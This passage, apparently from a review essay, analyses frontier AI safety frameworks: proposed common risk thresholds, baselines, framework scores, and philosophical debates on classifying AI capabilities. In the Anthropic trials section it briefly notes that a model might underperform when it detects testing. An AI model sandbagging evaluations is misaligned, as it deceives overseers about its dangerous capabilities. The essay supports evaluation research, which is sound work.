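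This threshold also doesn't match the harm calculation that is supposed to motivate it. For a model that never finishes The Last Ones but helps just as much with phishing and fraud, the same calculation gives $49.9 billion of added harm under public access, about fifty times the $1 billion reference figure. If dollars set the threshold, much weaker models would have crossed it. The minimum is meant to stand even if the dollar figures change. The expected-harm calculation is more useful for comparing ways of releasing a model than for deciding when a model has become dangerous.

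### No defensible number for biological weapons

For biology, Anterola and colleagues follow the six steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025): define scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of AI capability, estimate how much AI adds, and combine the results. Murray and colleagues base the third step, estimating the risk without AI, on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. That works for cyber crime, which has plenty of recorded incidents. But there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so experts can estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the number of deaths, but no one can check those estimates against events.

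The paper does develop the middle term, the chance of success. It divides an attack into six stages, from planning and acquiring materials to delivery and avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of getting through each one. AI helps most with information, while several of the later stages depend on materials and hands-on skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of getting through everything after that. Perfect advice on planning would double the overall chance of success, but only from 0.5% to 1%.

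For this reason, Koessler and colleagues insist on stating increases in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

The later stages give less protection than the multiplication suggests, because attackers can sometimes choose between routes. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Anterola and colleagues also cite research suggesting that automated laboratories and AI design tools are starting to lower the practical barriers.

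The available tests do not establish how much AI helps. Leading models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against about 22% for human experts, but the test covers only one stage. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 wrote protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of people without it. The figure was 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2, and Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the rise and fall could both be noise. A model might also underperform if it detects that it is being tested, and no other organisation can repeat these trials independently.

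Anterola and colleagues offer only a template for a minimum threshold. The threshold would be met if simulations based on expert estimates showed that AI raised the chance of a successful attack by some agreed factor, such as two, and that the gains came at the stages that now hold attackers back. The expert estimates for those stages don't exist yet. They call this a diagnosis of what evidence is missing. The diagnosis is useful, but without those estimates their method gives no usable threshold for biological weapons, one of the most widely listed dangers.

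### Speed as the measure for automated AI research

Automated AI research has no precedent, so Anterola and colleagues measure how fast AI is improving instead of trying to estimate the harm such research could do.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are closer than they look. Anthropic's refers to progress at double the normal rate, which the proposal interprets as lasting a year. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", which the proposal interprets as three. A year at double speed produces 12 months of extra progress, since (2 − 1) × 12 = 12. Three months at five times the speed produces the same amount, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. Google DeepMind's threshold mentions only substantial acceleration, so it is compatible with either. The proposed common minimum is progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months, because triggering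 it requires more advanced capabilities.

The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. It divides the gain in a company's score between two models by the time between them, then compares that rate with the company's earlier trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 and well short of five times.

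This is the easiest of the three thresholds to apply, because an outsider can calculate it from published scores. Oddly, though, a company that improved at four times its old rate for years would never cross it, although it would pass Anthropic's test within the first year. The two tests allow the same amount of extra progress only over the particular periods the proposal uses. Anthropic could still have been below the proposed common threshold when it told investors in November 2026 that it had met its own.

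A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower. And the score does not show whether faster progress came from automated research or from more computing power. The paper suggests examining what went into the research, but adds that very fast progress might justify more caution whatever its cause. That is reasonable, but it changes the category from automated research to rapid progress in general.

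### Fixed and marginal baselines

Anterola and colleagues calculate the normal rate of progress over a fixed period, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. If they kept updating this rate, a steady acceleration would raise it along with the results, and no model might ever stand out.

The same choice comes up in misuse, where evaluators have to decide what to compare a model with. A fixed baseline uses the tools available on a set date. For its biological threshold, OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's May 2025 policy used the online resources of 2023. A marginal baseline uses whatever is available when the model comes out. Amazon compares its models with current public research and tools, while Microsoft and Meta also take existing AI models into account.

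There is a sensible case for the marginal approach. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds little risk if it only lets people do what they can already do cheaply by other means, so withholding it would achieve little. The Frontier Model Forum adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

The main objection is the "risk creep" that the Forum warns about. If each release could raise the remaining risk by 5%, twenty releases could raise it to more than two and a half times its original level without any of them breaking the rule. Koessler and colleagues see a further danger in counting models that rivals are expected to release, since each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The problem is worse for open-weight models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)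 warns of a "slippery slope" if developers justify each open release by comparing it with the last one, because nobody can effectively withdraw a model once its weights are public.

Some developers combine the two baselines. According to the Forum's June 2025 survey, Anthropic used a fixed baseline to assess what a model could do, but could reconsider its safeguards if a rival reached the same threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI had a similar clause, which required it to confirm that any change to its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, to acknowledge the change publicly and to stay more protective than the rival. Even so, if each company promises only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, they can all lower their safeguards together.

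A fixed baseline suits a common minimum better. The strongest argument against a fixed baseline is that a careful company falls behind its rivals, but this argument is much weaker when the same minimum binds them all. Fixed baselines do become harder to use over time. Ordinary search engines now have AI built in, so it is already hard to give a control group only the tools of 2021. Whoever maintains the minimum could move the baseline date at announced intervals, so that any increase in the accepted risk would at least be a public decision.

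### Scoring every framework on one scale

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against the same 65 weighted criteria, although no common thresholds existed yet. The team, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, adapted the criteria largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

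| Developer | Overall score | Strongest area | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Governance (49%) | Analysis (21%) |
| OpenAI | 33% | Treatment (38%) | Analysis (28%) |
| G42 | 24% | Governance (38%) | Identification (17%) |
| Meta | 21% | Analysis (27%) | Governance (15%) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Treatment (27%) | Governance (12%) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Treatment (28%) | Identification (7%) |
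| Amazon | 18% | Treatment (23%) | Identification (11%) |
| xAI | 16% | Identification (22%) | Treatment (5%) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Governance (23%) | Analysis (11%) |
| Magic | 11% | Analysis (14%) | Treatment (8%) |
| Naver | 10% | Governance (18%) | Identification and analysis (7% each) |
| Cohere | 8% | Treatment (12%) | Analysis (5%) |

The median is 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a good deal without inventing anything new. The industry is also far from using expected harm, since no framework states the risk its developer will accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI comes close by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not say what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

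The scores are much better evidence of what companies have promised in writing than of how safe the companies are. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could score well for having a clear threshold even if the threshold was too high to be useful. Companies may also do more or less than they promise. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

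The rankings also depend on the criteria used. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in this exercise, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The exercise shows that one organisation can compare all the frameworks in detail and publish its reasons, but it does not show which company's threshold is stricter. A common minimum would make that comparison possible.

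### Objections to a common minimum

Multiplying three uncertain numbers can produce a result that looks more exact than any of them. In the ransomware example, Anterola and colleagues take the 60% chance of success from The Last Ones, but they also estimate that chance by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4%. With that figure, the $12 billion falls to about $1.7 billion. They also chose the inputs for their ten pathways so that the total without AI would be $500 billion, a figure with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The release multipliers have no published source.

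In response, the paper limits its firm conclusions to public access. Its estimate of the added harm from public access would have to be nearly seventy times too high for the true figure to be below $1 billion. The main calculation leaves out the ways AI helps defenders, but even if better defences cancelled all the added harm from low-skill crime, about $18 billion would remain. The paper's conclusion that access for vetted users might be acceptable is much less secure, because it depends on the unsourced multipliers.

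Explicit guesses still have an advantage over words like "severe" because critics can change them. Someone who thinks AI would add 2% more ransomware attempts instead of 10% can redo the calculation and get $2.4 billion. That makes such models worth publishing, but it is a poor reason to write their results into a rule.

A company that meets an official minimum can claim to have done enough, so the minimum may become a maximum in practice. Anterola and colleagues allow stricter thresholds but give companies no particular reason to adopt them, and for AI research they deliberately chose a minimum that all three leading companies could already accept. A company with a stricter test, such as Anthropic, might be tempted to relax it.

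How serious this risk is depends on what companies would do without a minimum, and their record so far is not encouraging. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and the typical framework scores only a third as high as one that followed existing best practice would. A minimum would probably raise the weakest standards more than it lowered the strongest. The risk is smaller still if companies remain bound by their own stricter promises. California law already penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, though this may also encourage them to promise less.

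Anterola and colleagues chose cyber, biology and AI research as their categories because the main companies already track them. A common minimum would therefore strengthen testing in areas that developers already watch, and might draw attention away from manipulation, misaligned AI or dangers that nobody has listed yet. It could also cover too few companies. Stelling and colleagues note that six developers that promised frameworks at Seoul, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published them, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published one. A minimum that leaves out serious competitors does little to reduce the pressure on other companies to match the weakest standards.

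More categories can be added to the initial three, but the same method will not always work for them. Murray and colleagues point out, for instance, that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline level of risk without AI to subtract. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) examines how organisations find, assess and reduce risks, rather than starting from a fixed list of them.

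A common minimum could borrow from that approach by requiring every developer to look for unlisted dangers and to explain what it has left out. Few do either at present. No framework scored above 10% for its plans to identify new kinds of risk, and only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. Cohere does say that it leaves out autonomy and self-replication because the research on them is still immature, which lets other developers see its reasoning, though they may disagree with it.

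## The case for several classifications side by side

A common minimum requires developers to agree on at least a few categories. Some philosophers and sociologists of science would dispute that a mismatch between lists is a fault. They are pluralists about classification, who think people can sort the same things in several sound ways because they have different purposes. A company deciding on a release, a regulator reading the company's report and a researcher looking for gaps in testing may each need a different list.

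### Many sound ways to divide the same things

The philosopher John Dupré (2025) bases his version of the argument on biology. He argues in *Disorder* that classification is always relative to a purpose, and gives the example of cedar. To a carpenter, cedar is a kind of wood that resists rot and often repels moths. In Europe it generally comes from trees of the genus *Cedrus*. In the United States, eastern red cedar is a juniper and western red cedar is a cypress. A botanist would put these three kinds of tree in different groups, but someone lining a wardrobe has good reason to put them together.

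Scientists also disagree among themselves. According to Dupré, biologists use more than two dozen definitions of a species, some based on evolutionary history and others on ecology, physiology or genetics. One familiar definition, a group of organisms that breed with each other, is hard to apply to organisms that reproduce asexually. Dupré sees no reason to expect that the definitions will always pick out the same groups, or that any one of them will serve every purpose in biology.

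He calls his view "promiscuous realism". The "realism" rules out the idea that any list is as good as any other. Cedar resists rot whatever people call it. Sorting AI models by the first letter of their names would be consistent and leave nothing out, but it would not help anyone choose safeguards.

Dupré also accepts a practical case for one general system. If someone records an orca eating a seal, shared names let other people use the record. He denies only that the shared system captures the one true structure of nature. The same reasoning would support common headings for AI incident reports, even if no list of AI dangers is the one correct list.

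The philosopher Ingo Brigandt argues in *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about natural kinds* that ethical and political aims can also legitimately shape categories, and that these may have to be the aims of the people affected rather than the scientists' own. This bears on AI safety frameworks, most of which omit discrimination because developers reserve them for sudden catastrophes. People whom an AI system has wrongly refused a job could reasonably want discrimination included.

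### What a list makes visible

Bowker and Star (1999) write in *Sorting Things Out* that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They regard this as unavoidable and not bad in itself, but they insist that it is an ethical choice. For example, by 1930 international statistics counted an adult's starvation as a misfortune and a child's as homicide. The physical cause was the same, but the categories now also recorded a judgement about blame.

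A developer's list has a similar effect, because the dangers on it get thresholds and regular reports that other dangers may not.

Bowker and Star describe an ideal classification as one that applies consistent principles, has categories that do not overlap, and covers everything in its field. They found no working system that met all three conditions. The International Classification of Diseases, which health authorities use to compare illness and death across countries, mixes at least four principles. For some lymphatic cancers it uses a compromise between rival schemes, with a note that exact equivalents are not always available. Yet officials have kept it in use since the 1890s, revising it roughly every ten years. A list of AI dangers that falls short of this ideal could also be useful, provided its users know where it falls short.

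Groups that use different categories still have to work together. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied how people did this at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. *Boundary Objects*, an online summary of the case, lists the museum's director, its main patron, university administrators, amateur collectors and trappers among the participants, all with different concerns. They cooperated partly through what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which several groups can use without agreeing on what the objects mean. The groups share a loose definition of such an object, and each tightens it for its own work. For instance, a trapper might see a specimen as income, while a zoologist might see it as evidence.

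Similarly, people who file The Last Ones under cyber, classify it by who acts, or use it as a threshold don't need to accept one another's categories, because they can all use the same record of which steps a model completed.

Shared wording is a riskier kind of boundary object. The word "significant" in developers' biological thresholds makes cooperation easier, but it also makes developers seem to agree more than they do, because each interprets the word for itself. In the museum case, cooperation between amateurs and professionals depended on standardised methods as well as flexible meanings, according to *Boundary Object*, a page from Hungary's Museum of Ethnography.

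### Whether some divisions follow real structure

The case for pluralism is much weaker if some classifications are better than others for nearly everyone. Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, a critique of Dupré's 1993 book *The Disorder of Things*, thinks this may be true even of species. He suggests that biologists may disagree simply because their work is unfinished. He compares their situation to astronomy in the late sixteenth century, when it would have been premature to conclude that several accounts of the heavens were equally good.

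Wilson also doubts that the definitions of species are rivals. Ancestry, reproduction and physical form are connected, so biologists might combine them in a single account. Or the definitions may apply to different organisms, with form mattering most in botany and microbiology, and ancestry and reproduction mattering most in zoology.

Wilson points to the philosopher Richard Boyd's idea of property clusters as a promising model for a combined account. On this view, a natural category is a group of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Anyone who observes a few of the properties can predict the rest, which is useful whatever the purpose.

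AI capabilities could form such clusters. Suppose that models good at running cyber attacks without human help were also reliably good at running laboratory experiments without it, but that a model's skill at advising human hackers was a poor predictor of either. Classifying capabilities by whether the model or a human acts, rather than by subject, would then let evaluators predict results on tests they had not run. This advantage would not depend on anyone's preferences.

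In *Promiscuous Realism* (1996), a reply to Wilson, Dupré concedes that biologists might one day agree on a single definition of species, but he thinks it unlikely because evolution is a varied set of processes and there is no reason to expect it to produce one privileged set of categories. Even if each specialty used only one classification, some biologists would still need several. Ecologists study how very different organisms interact, so if microbiologists and ornithologists classify on different principles, ecologists have to use both.

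The ecology argument also applies well to AI incidents. One attack may involve a human criminal, an AI agent and a stolen password, so an investigator may need to classify it both by subject and by who acted. Wilson's argument is stronger for lists of capabilities than for lists of risks. A capability list implies that certain abilities belong together, and test results could show that they do not. Even then, the results may leave some choice, because statisticians can "rotate" the underlying factors into different sets that fit the scores equally well. A risk list also depends on how severe a harm must be to be included and which harms developers should answer for. Discoveries about models would not settle those questions, so more than one list of risks will probably remain useful.

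### When two taxonomies conflict

Lists can differ without disagreeing. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of two taxonomies puts every item in exactly one category. They can then come into conflict in three ways:

- **Refinement.** Taxonomy A refines taxonomy B if every category in A fits entirely inside a category in B. For example, Anthropic's two weapons categories, novel and non-novel, roughly refine OpenAI's single category for biological and chemical weapons.
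- **Cross-cutting.** Two taxonomies cut across each other if a category in one overlaps a category in the other and neither contains the other. "Cyber" and "autonomous" do this, because some cyber attacks have a human in charge and some autonomous work is in biology.
- **Contradiction.** Two taxonomies give contradictory verdicts if, taken together, they imply that the same item both has and lacks some property under the same conditions. An example would be one evaluator classing a model as able to finish The Last Ones within 100 million tokens, and another classing it as unable to.

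Two classifications conflict on a matter of fact only if they contradict each other. Both can be right when one refines the other, when their categories cut across each other, or when each is more detailed in a different area, as when one developer subdivides weapons and another subdivides autonomy.

Readers can check whether a conflict is real or only a difference in definitions by replacing each category's name with its definition. If one company rates a model "high" for cyber risk and another does not, they contradict each other only if they mean the same thing by "high". The same check shows that Anthropic's two statements about automated research in November 2026 are compatible, because they were about different things.

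Some remaining disputes are about definitions, such as whether a given amount of damage is "catastrophic". More testing would not settle them, because the two sides disagree about where to set the threshold. If two statements still contradict each other once their terms are clear, at least one of them is false, even if the lists they come from have different purposes.

### How categories can reverse a ranking

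Cross-cutting lists do not contradict each other, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about which of two models is more capable. Suppose evaluators give models X and Y three tasks: helping a human with a cyber attack, carrying out a cyber attack alone, and helping a human with a biology problem. The scores, all invented, are out of 100:

| Task | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted cyber | 60 | 60 |
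| Autonomous cyber | 80 | 30 |
| Assisted biology | 20 | 70 |

The evaluators now group the tasks, take the mean score in each category, and average the category means:

| Classification | Category | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| By subject | Cyber | 70 | 45 |
| By subject | Biology | 20 | 70 |
| By subject | **Average** | **45** | **57.5** |
| By who acts | Assisted | 40 | 65 |
| By who acts | Autonomous | 80 | 30 |
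| By who acts | **Average** | **60** | **47.5** |

Y is ahead by 12.5 points under the first classification and behind by 12.5 under the second, although no score has changed. A plain average of the three tasks would give both models 53.3, so the difference comes entirely from how the tasks are grouped.

This happens because grouping tasks also weights them. Each category counts for half of the total, so a task alone in its category counts twice as much as a task that shares one. Classifying by subject gives biology a weight of one half and each cyber task a quarter. Classifying by who acts instead gives a weight of one half to autonomous cyber, X's best task.

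Dupré describes a similar effect in economics. Statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a "basket" of goods, but prices do not all change at the same rate. If food and housing get more expensive while luxuries get cheaper, poorer people may face higher inflation than the official average, even if that average is accurate for its basket. They then lose out if their wages or benefits rise only in line with the official figure. An average capability score similarly depends on the choice of tasks and their weights.

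The choice of classification can affect safeguards as well as rankings. Suppose a developer has to add safeguards whenever a model's mean score in any category reaches 70. Model X needs them under either classification. Model Y needs them if the developer classifies tasks by subject, because it scores 70 in biology, but not if the developer classifies them by who acts, because its weaker cyber result lowers its mean for assisted tasks to 65.

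A developer could therefore pick whichever classification gave the more convenient answer. Choosing the categories before seeing any results would make this harder, as would publishing the score for each task so that others can regroup the tasks. The task scores also show whether regrouping could reverse the ranking. If X had done at least as well as Y on every task, no way of grouping and averaging the tasks could have put Y ahead.

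### Crosswalks and what they lose

A crosswalk maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of another, so that people who use different taxonomies can exchange results. It is easy to make when one taxonomy subdivides the categories of the other. Items in the finer categories can then be moved directly into the broader ones, but moving them back requires examining each item again. When the categories of two taxonomies only partly overlap, the mapping is many-to-many, and a category in either taxonomy may correspond to parts of several categories in the other.

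A crosswalk between categories cannot recover details that an average has removed. In the example above, X's mean score for cyber is 70. Someone who sees only that figure cannot tell whether X scored 60 with a human and 80 alone, or the reverse, and needs the original task scores to work out X's score for autonomous tasks.

In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, bank researcher Hudson (2026) builds a working crosswalk between two classifications. He assigns 452 public benchmarks to 41 work activities from O\*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations, and links those activities to 38 areas of banking from BIAN, an industry standard. A bank can then use the published scores of 288 models to see which ones look promising for, say, compliance work, without testing them all.

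For each activity, Hudson compares the models in pairs on every relevant benchmark. The higher scorer's rating rises by an amount that depends on how useful the benchmark is. A benchmark counts for more if it still separates the best models, if many recent models have a score on it, and if the newest models are among them. A model's score for an area of banking is normally the plain average of its ratings for the activities linked to that area.

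Both steps are many-to-many. There are 1,750 links between benchmarks and activities, or nearly four per benchmark, and Hudson does not correct for double counting. MMLU, a general-knowledge test, counts towards at least three activities, including "Analyzing Data or Information". Through those three alone, a single MMLU result can affect 12 of the 38 banking areas. A model's high scores in several areas may therefore come from much the same tests.

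The mapping removes some distinctions altogether. Trade banking and wholesale trading are separate areas in BIAN, but the mapping ties both entirely to "Analyzing Data or Information", so every model must get the same score in both. Someone who saw only the final scores might take this as evidence that the two kinds of work need the same abilities, even though the mapping makes the scores equal whether or not they do.

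A benchmark's original purpose can also be lost. Hudson's list for "Assisting and Caring for Others" includes, without explanation, WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Because the higher scorer wins, a model that knows more about such weapons could get a better rating for caring for others, while safety evaluators would treat the same score as a warning.

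Hudson calls his mappings a "candidate" set and says that nobody has validated them. He tested four ways of weighting the benchmarks, and the model rankings stayed similar, with every correlation above 0.90. But he never varied the mappings, so his checks do not show how much the rankings depend on how he assigned the benchmarks. A second team could test this by assigning the same benchmarks independently and comparing the results, which Hudson says his use of outside standards makes possible.

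The crosswalk does have one advantage over a list drawn up from existing tests. Because Hudson starts with the work people do, he can see that 17 of the 41 activities, such as coaching staff and resolving conflicts, have no public benchmark. He keeps them in the taxonomy so that the gaps remain visible. Hudson suggests that banks use the scores to shortlist models, assess new suppliers, choose substitutes for models already in use and decide when to re-evaluate them. A rough crosswalk may be good enough for a shortlist, since the bank will test the shortlisted models anyway. It would be a poor basis for a safety threshold, where a mapping mistake could lead a developer to leave out a safeguard.

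### Whether variety shows which list works

Keeping several lists also has a practical benefit, because if developers try different ones, others can learn from what happens. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, acknowledge that the variety among safety frameworks makes coordination harder, but suggest that it "may also reveal which approaches prove most effective over time". They are discussing whole frameworks, but the argument would also apply to lists of categories.

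For that to work, someone has to be able to see what happened and connect it to the list. A list could fail in at least three visible ways:

- A model causes harm of a kind that the list does not include.
- A model causes harm that the list does include, but without first reaching the threshold.
- A model reaches a threshold and gets costly safeguards that later evidence shows were unnecessary.

Little of this information is available so far. Bengio and colleagues report that many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to real-world effects, and that even leading companies often lack a system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. They also cite an analysis of 20 organisations, few of which published their full methods or systematically checked whether their controls matched what happened in practice.

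Better records would not be enough to show which list better prevents the worst harms, because these should be very rare. Suppose that one list lets through a catastrophe on average once in 50 years of a company's operation, and a better list once in 100. Six companies use each list for two years. There is about a 70% chance that none of the twelve has a catastrophe, in which case the trial would provide almost no evidence about which list is better. If a catastrophe did happen, the list might not be the cause, since the companies also differ in their models, customers and safeguards. An absence of incidents could mean that a category was unnecessary or that it prompted safeguards that worked.

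Bowker and Star point out that the best standard does not necessarily win, so the better list may not be the one that spreads. Standards often succeed because they had better marketing or built on what people already used, and they are then difficult and expensive to change. Companies may also prefer a list because it is less demanding, a concern that motivates proposals for a common minimum.

In a better experiment, independent reviewers would classify the same incidents, near misses and test results under every list, using only what was known at the time. They could then count the cases that fit no category, the warnings that came too late and the cases on which reviewers disagreed. This would not require a catastrophe, and differences between companies would matter less because the evidence would be the same for every list. The reviewers would still have to score each list against its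 own purpose. A release policy has failed if it misses a serious danger, but a list for finding gaps in testing may be useful even if many of the dangers on it never cause harm.

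## The case for deriving categories from a theory of capability or from test data

Pluralists accept several classifications because people have several purposes. Other researchers think evaluators should first find out which abilities explain a model's results and then build the categories from those abilities. On this view, "cyber" is only a name for a group of tests. A model's results on them depend on abilities such as memory, planning and technical knowledge, which also affect its results on tests with other names.

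GLM-5.2 could have stalled on The Last Ones because of weak cyber skill or weak planning, and a score filed under "cyber" doesn't distinguish between them. If the problem was planning, the model would probably stall on a long biology task too, and better planning would make it more capable at both. If it lacked a cyber skill, there would be no reason to expect it to stall on the biology task or to improve at both tasks with better planning.

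*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to the high jump. If you know an athlete can clear two metres, you can predict that she will fail at three, but you can't predict this from knowing only that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because you don't know how high the bars were.

Researchers can look for the underlying abilities by starting from a theory, usually of human thinking, or by searching for patterns in test scores.

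### A taxonomy built from human psychology

Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, start from theory. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, wanted to explain what it calls "ability inversion", in which a model does well on advanced reasoning but stumbles over counting or simple rules. Its taxonomy has 14 domains of ability, divided into 91 subskills and arranged in three layers:

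- The primitive layer contains perception, attention and memory.
- The constructed layer contains reasoning, emotion, theory of mind (working out what others believe and want) and two kinds of language competence, one for literal meaning and one for meaning in context.
- The integrative layer contains metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), social reasoning, planning and decision-making, creativity, cultural competence and moral reasoning.

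The team collected candidate abilities from textbooks on cognitive psychology and neuroscience. Ten research assistants then searched 50 years of literature for influential theories and tests of each. The team merged overlapping candidates and dropped those with no counterpart in a model's behaviour, such as fine motor control. Finally, it rewrote the definitions to refer to observable behaviour and produced a codebook for labelling research papers. It included a warning about false matches, since engineers also use "attention" and "memory" for parts of a model.

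The team used two criteria to assign abilities to layers. Abilities that appear early in childhood generally went lower, as did abilities that other abilities rely on. Language is above memory, for example, because following a long text requires remembering how it began. When the criteria conflicted, the team gave more weight to the second.

The layers are the most ambitious part of the taxonomy because they imply predictions. If language relies on memory in AI models as it does in people, a model with a poor memory should struggle with long texts, and training its memory should help. Fang and colleagues haven't tested this. They acknowledge that their process "does not independently validate its proposed dependency relations", and they recommend improving a lower ability and checking whether the higher one improves too. Ability inversion is also a reason for doubt, because a model that reasons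 well but can't count reliably hasn't acquired its skills in the order people do.

Some of the borrowed definitions also fit people better than machines. One subskill of perception is "sensory signal transduction", which the codebook defines as turning physical input into neural activity. The paper says elsewhere that it does not mean this by perception in a language model.

### Which abilities researchers study

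Fang and colleagues then used the taxonomy to map recent research. Three language models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each read 31,505 papers from four major AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. They judged which papers were about the capabilities of language models and labelled the abilities involved, separating those that a paper studied directly from those it only touched on. A majority vote settled most papers, and a fourth model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided the remaining 8,583. In the end 15,934 papers counted as relevant:

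| Domain | Papers studying it directly | Share of relevant papers | Most common subskill, with its share of those papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1,954 | 12.3% | Pattern recognition (99.2%) |
| Attention | 722 | 4.5% | Selective attention (99.3%) |
| Memory | 916 | 5.7% | Working memory (69.1%) |
| Language: literal meaning | 3,551 | 22.3% | Combining word meanings (91.4%) |
| Language: meaning in context | 560 | 3.5% | Suiting language to context (97.5%) |
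| Reasoning | 3,388 | 21.3% | Deduction (67.7%) |
| Emotion | 162 | 1.0% | Recognising emotions (99.4%) |
| Theory of mind | 114 | 0.7% | Perspective taking (82.5%) |
| Metacognition | 482 | 3.0% | Monitoring (98.3%) |
| Social reasoning | 281 | 1.8% | Interpreting social information in context (81.9%) |
| Planning and decision-making | 2,149 | 13.5% | Comparing and selecting options (93.0%) |
| Creativity | 75 | 0.5% | Producing ideas (100%) |
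| Cultural competence | 95 | 0.6% | Using cultural knowledge (100%) |
| Moral reasoning | 100 | 0.6% | Moral judgement (100%) |

Six domains each appear in fewer than 2% of the papers. Well-covered domains can also have gaps that safety evaluators would want filled. Nearly all the papers on attention study how models pick out relevant information, but only 22% study how they stay focused over time, which a 32-step attack would require. Every paper on moral reasoning examines moral judgement, but only 11% examine whether a model acts on it.

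Benchmarks are similarly concentrated. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences to see how well benchmarks capture the abilities they claim to measure. According to Fang and colleagues, reasoning made up 18.5% of what those benchmarks set out to test. The review warns that a high score can mislead researchers and policymakers when the link between a task and an ability is weak.

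The Fudan figures show what researchers study, not how capable models are or how much attention a domain deserves. They also depend on how the codebook defines each domain. Theory of mind and social reasoning appear together in 62 papers, about 31 times as often as chance would predict. Some of these papers would have qualified for both labels whatever they found, because both domains include a subskill for understanding another person's perspective, so the overlap may not mean that the two abilities are closely connected. The same applies to language and reasoning, which appear together in 1,864 papers, because one of the language subskills is recognising when statements imply or contradict each other.

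### Other maps of ability

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a taxonomy of ten faculties that also draws on human psychology. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

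Evaluators would test an AI system on private tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues call the taxonomy a starting point and report large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

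More than 50 experts developed the OECD's nine "beta" indicators over five years. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* rates AI on five-level scales. Three of them concern seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, robotic intelligence and manipulation. The other six cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (together with critical thinking), and memory (together with learning and knowledge). The OECD uses "manipulation" to mean handling objects, while a developer's safety framework uses it to mean influencing people, so a crosswalk that matched the two lists by name would wrongly treat robotic grip and election interference as the same capability.

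The OECD's indicators are meant to help policymakers understand how AI will affect work and education, or check companies' claims about progress. A later paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, compares the indicators with what different occupations require.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; a version was published in *Nature* in 2026) goes further towards measurement by rating questions on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that makes no such demand, to 5+. As a rule of thumb, each level is ten times harder than the one below, so about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 4.

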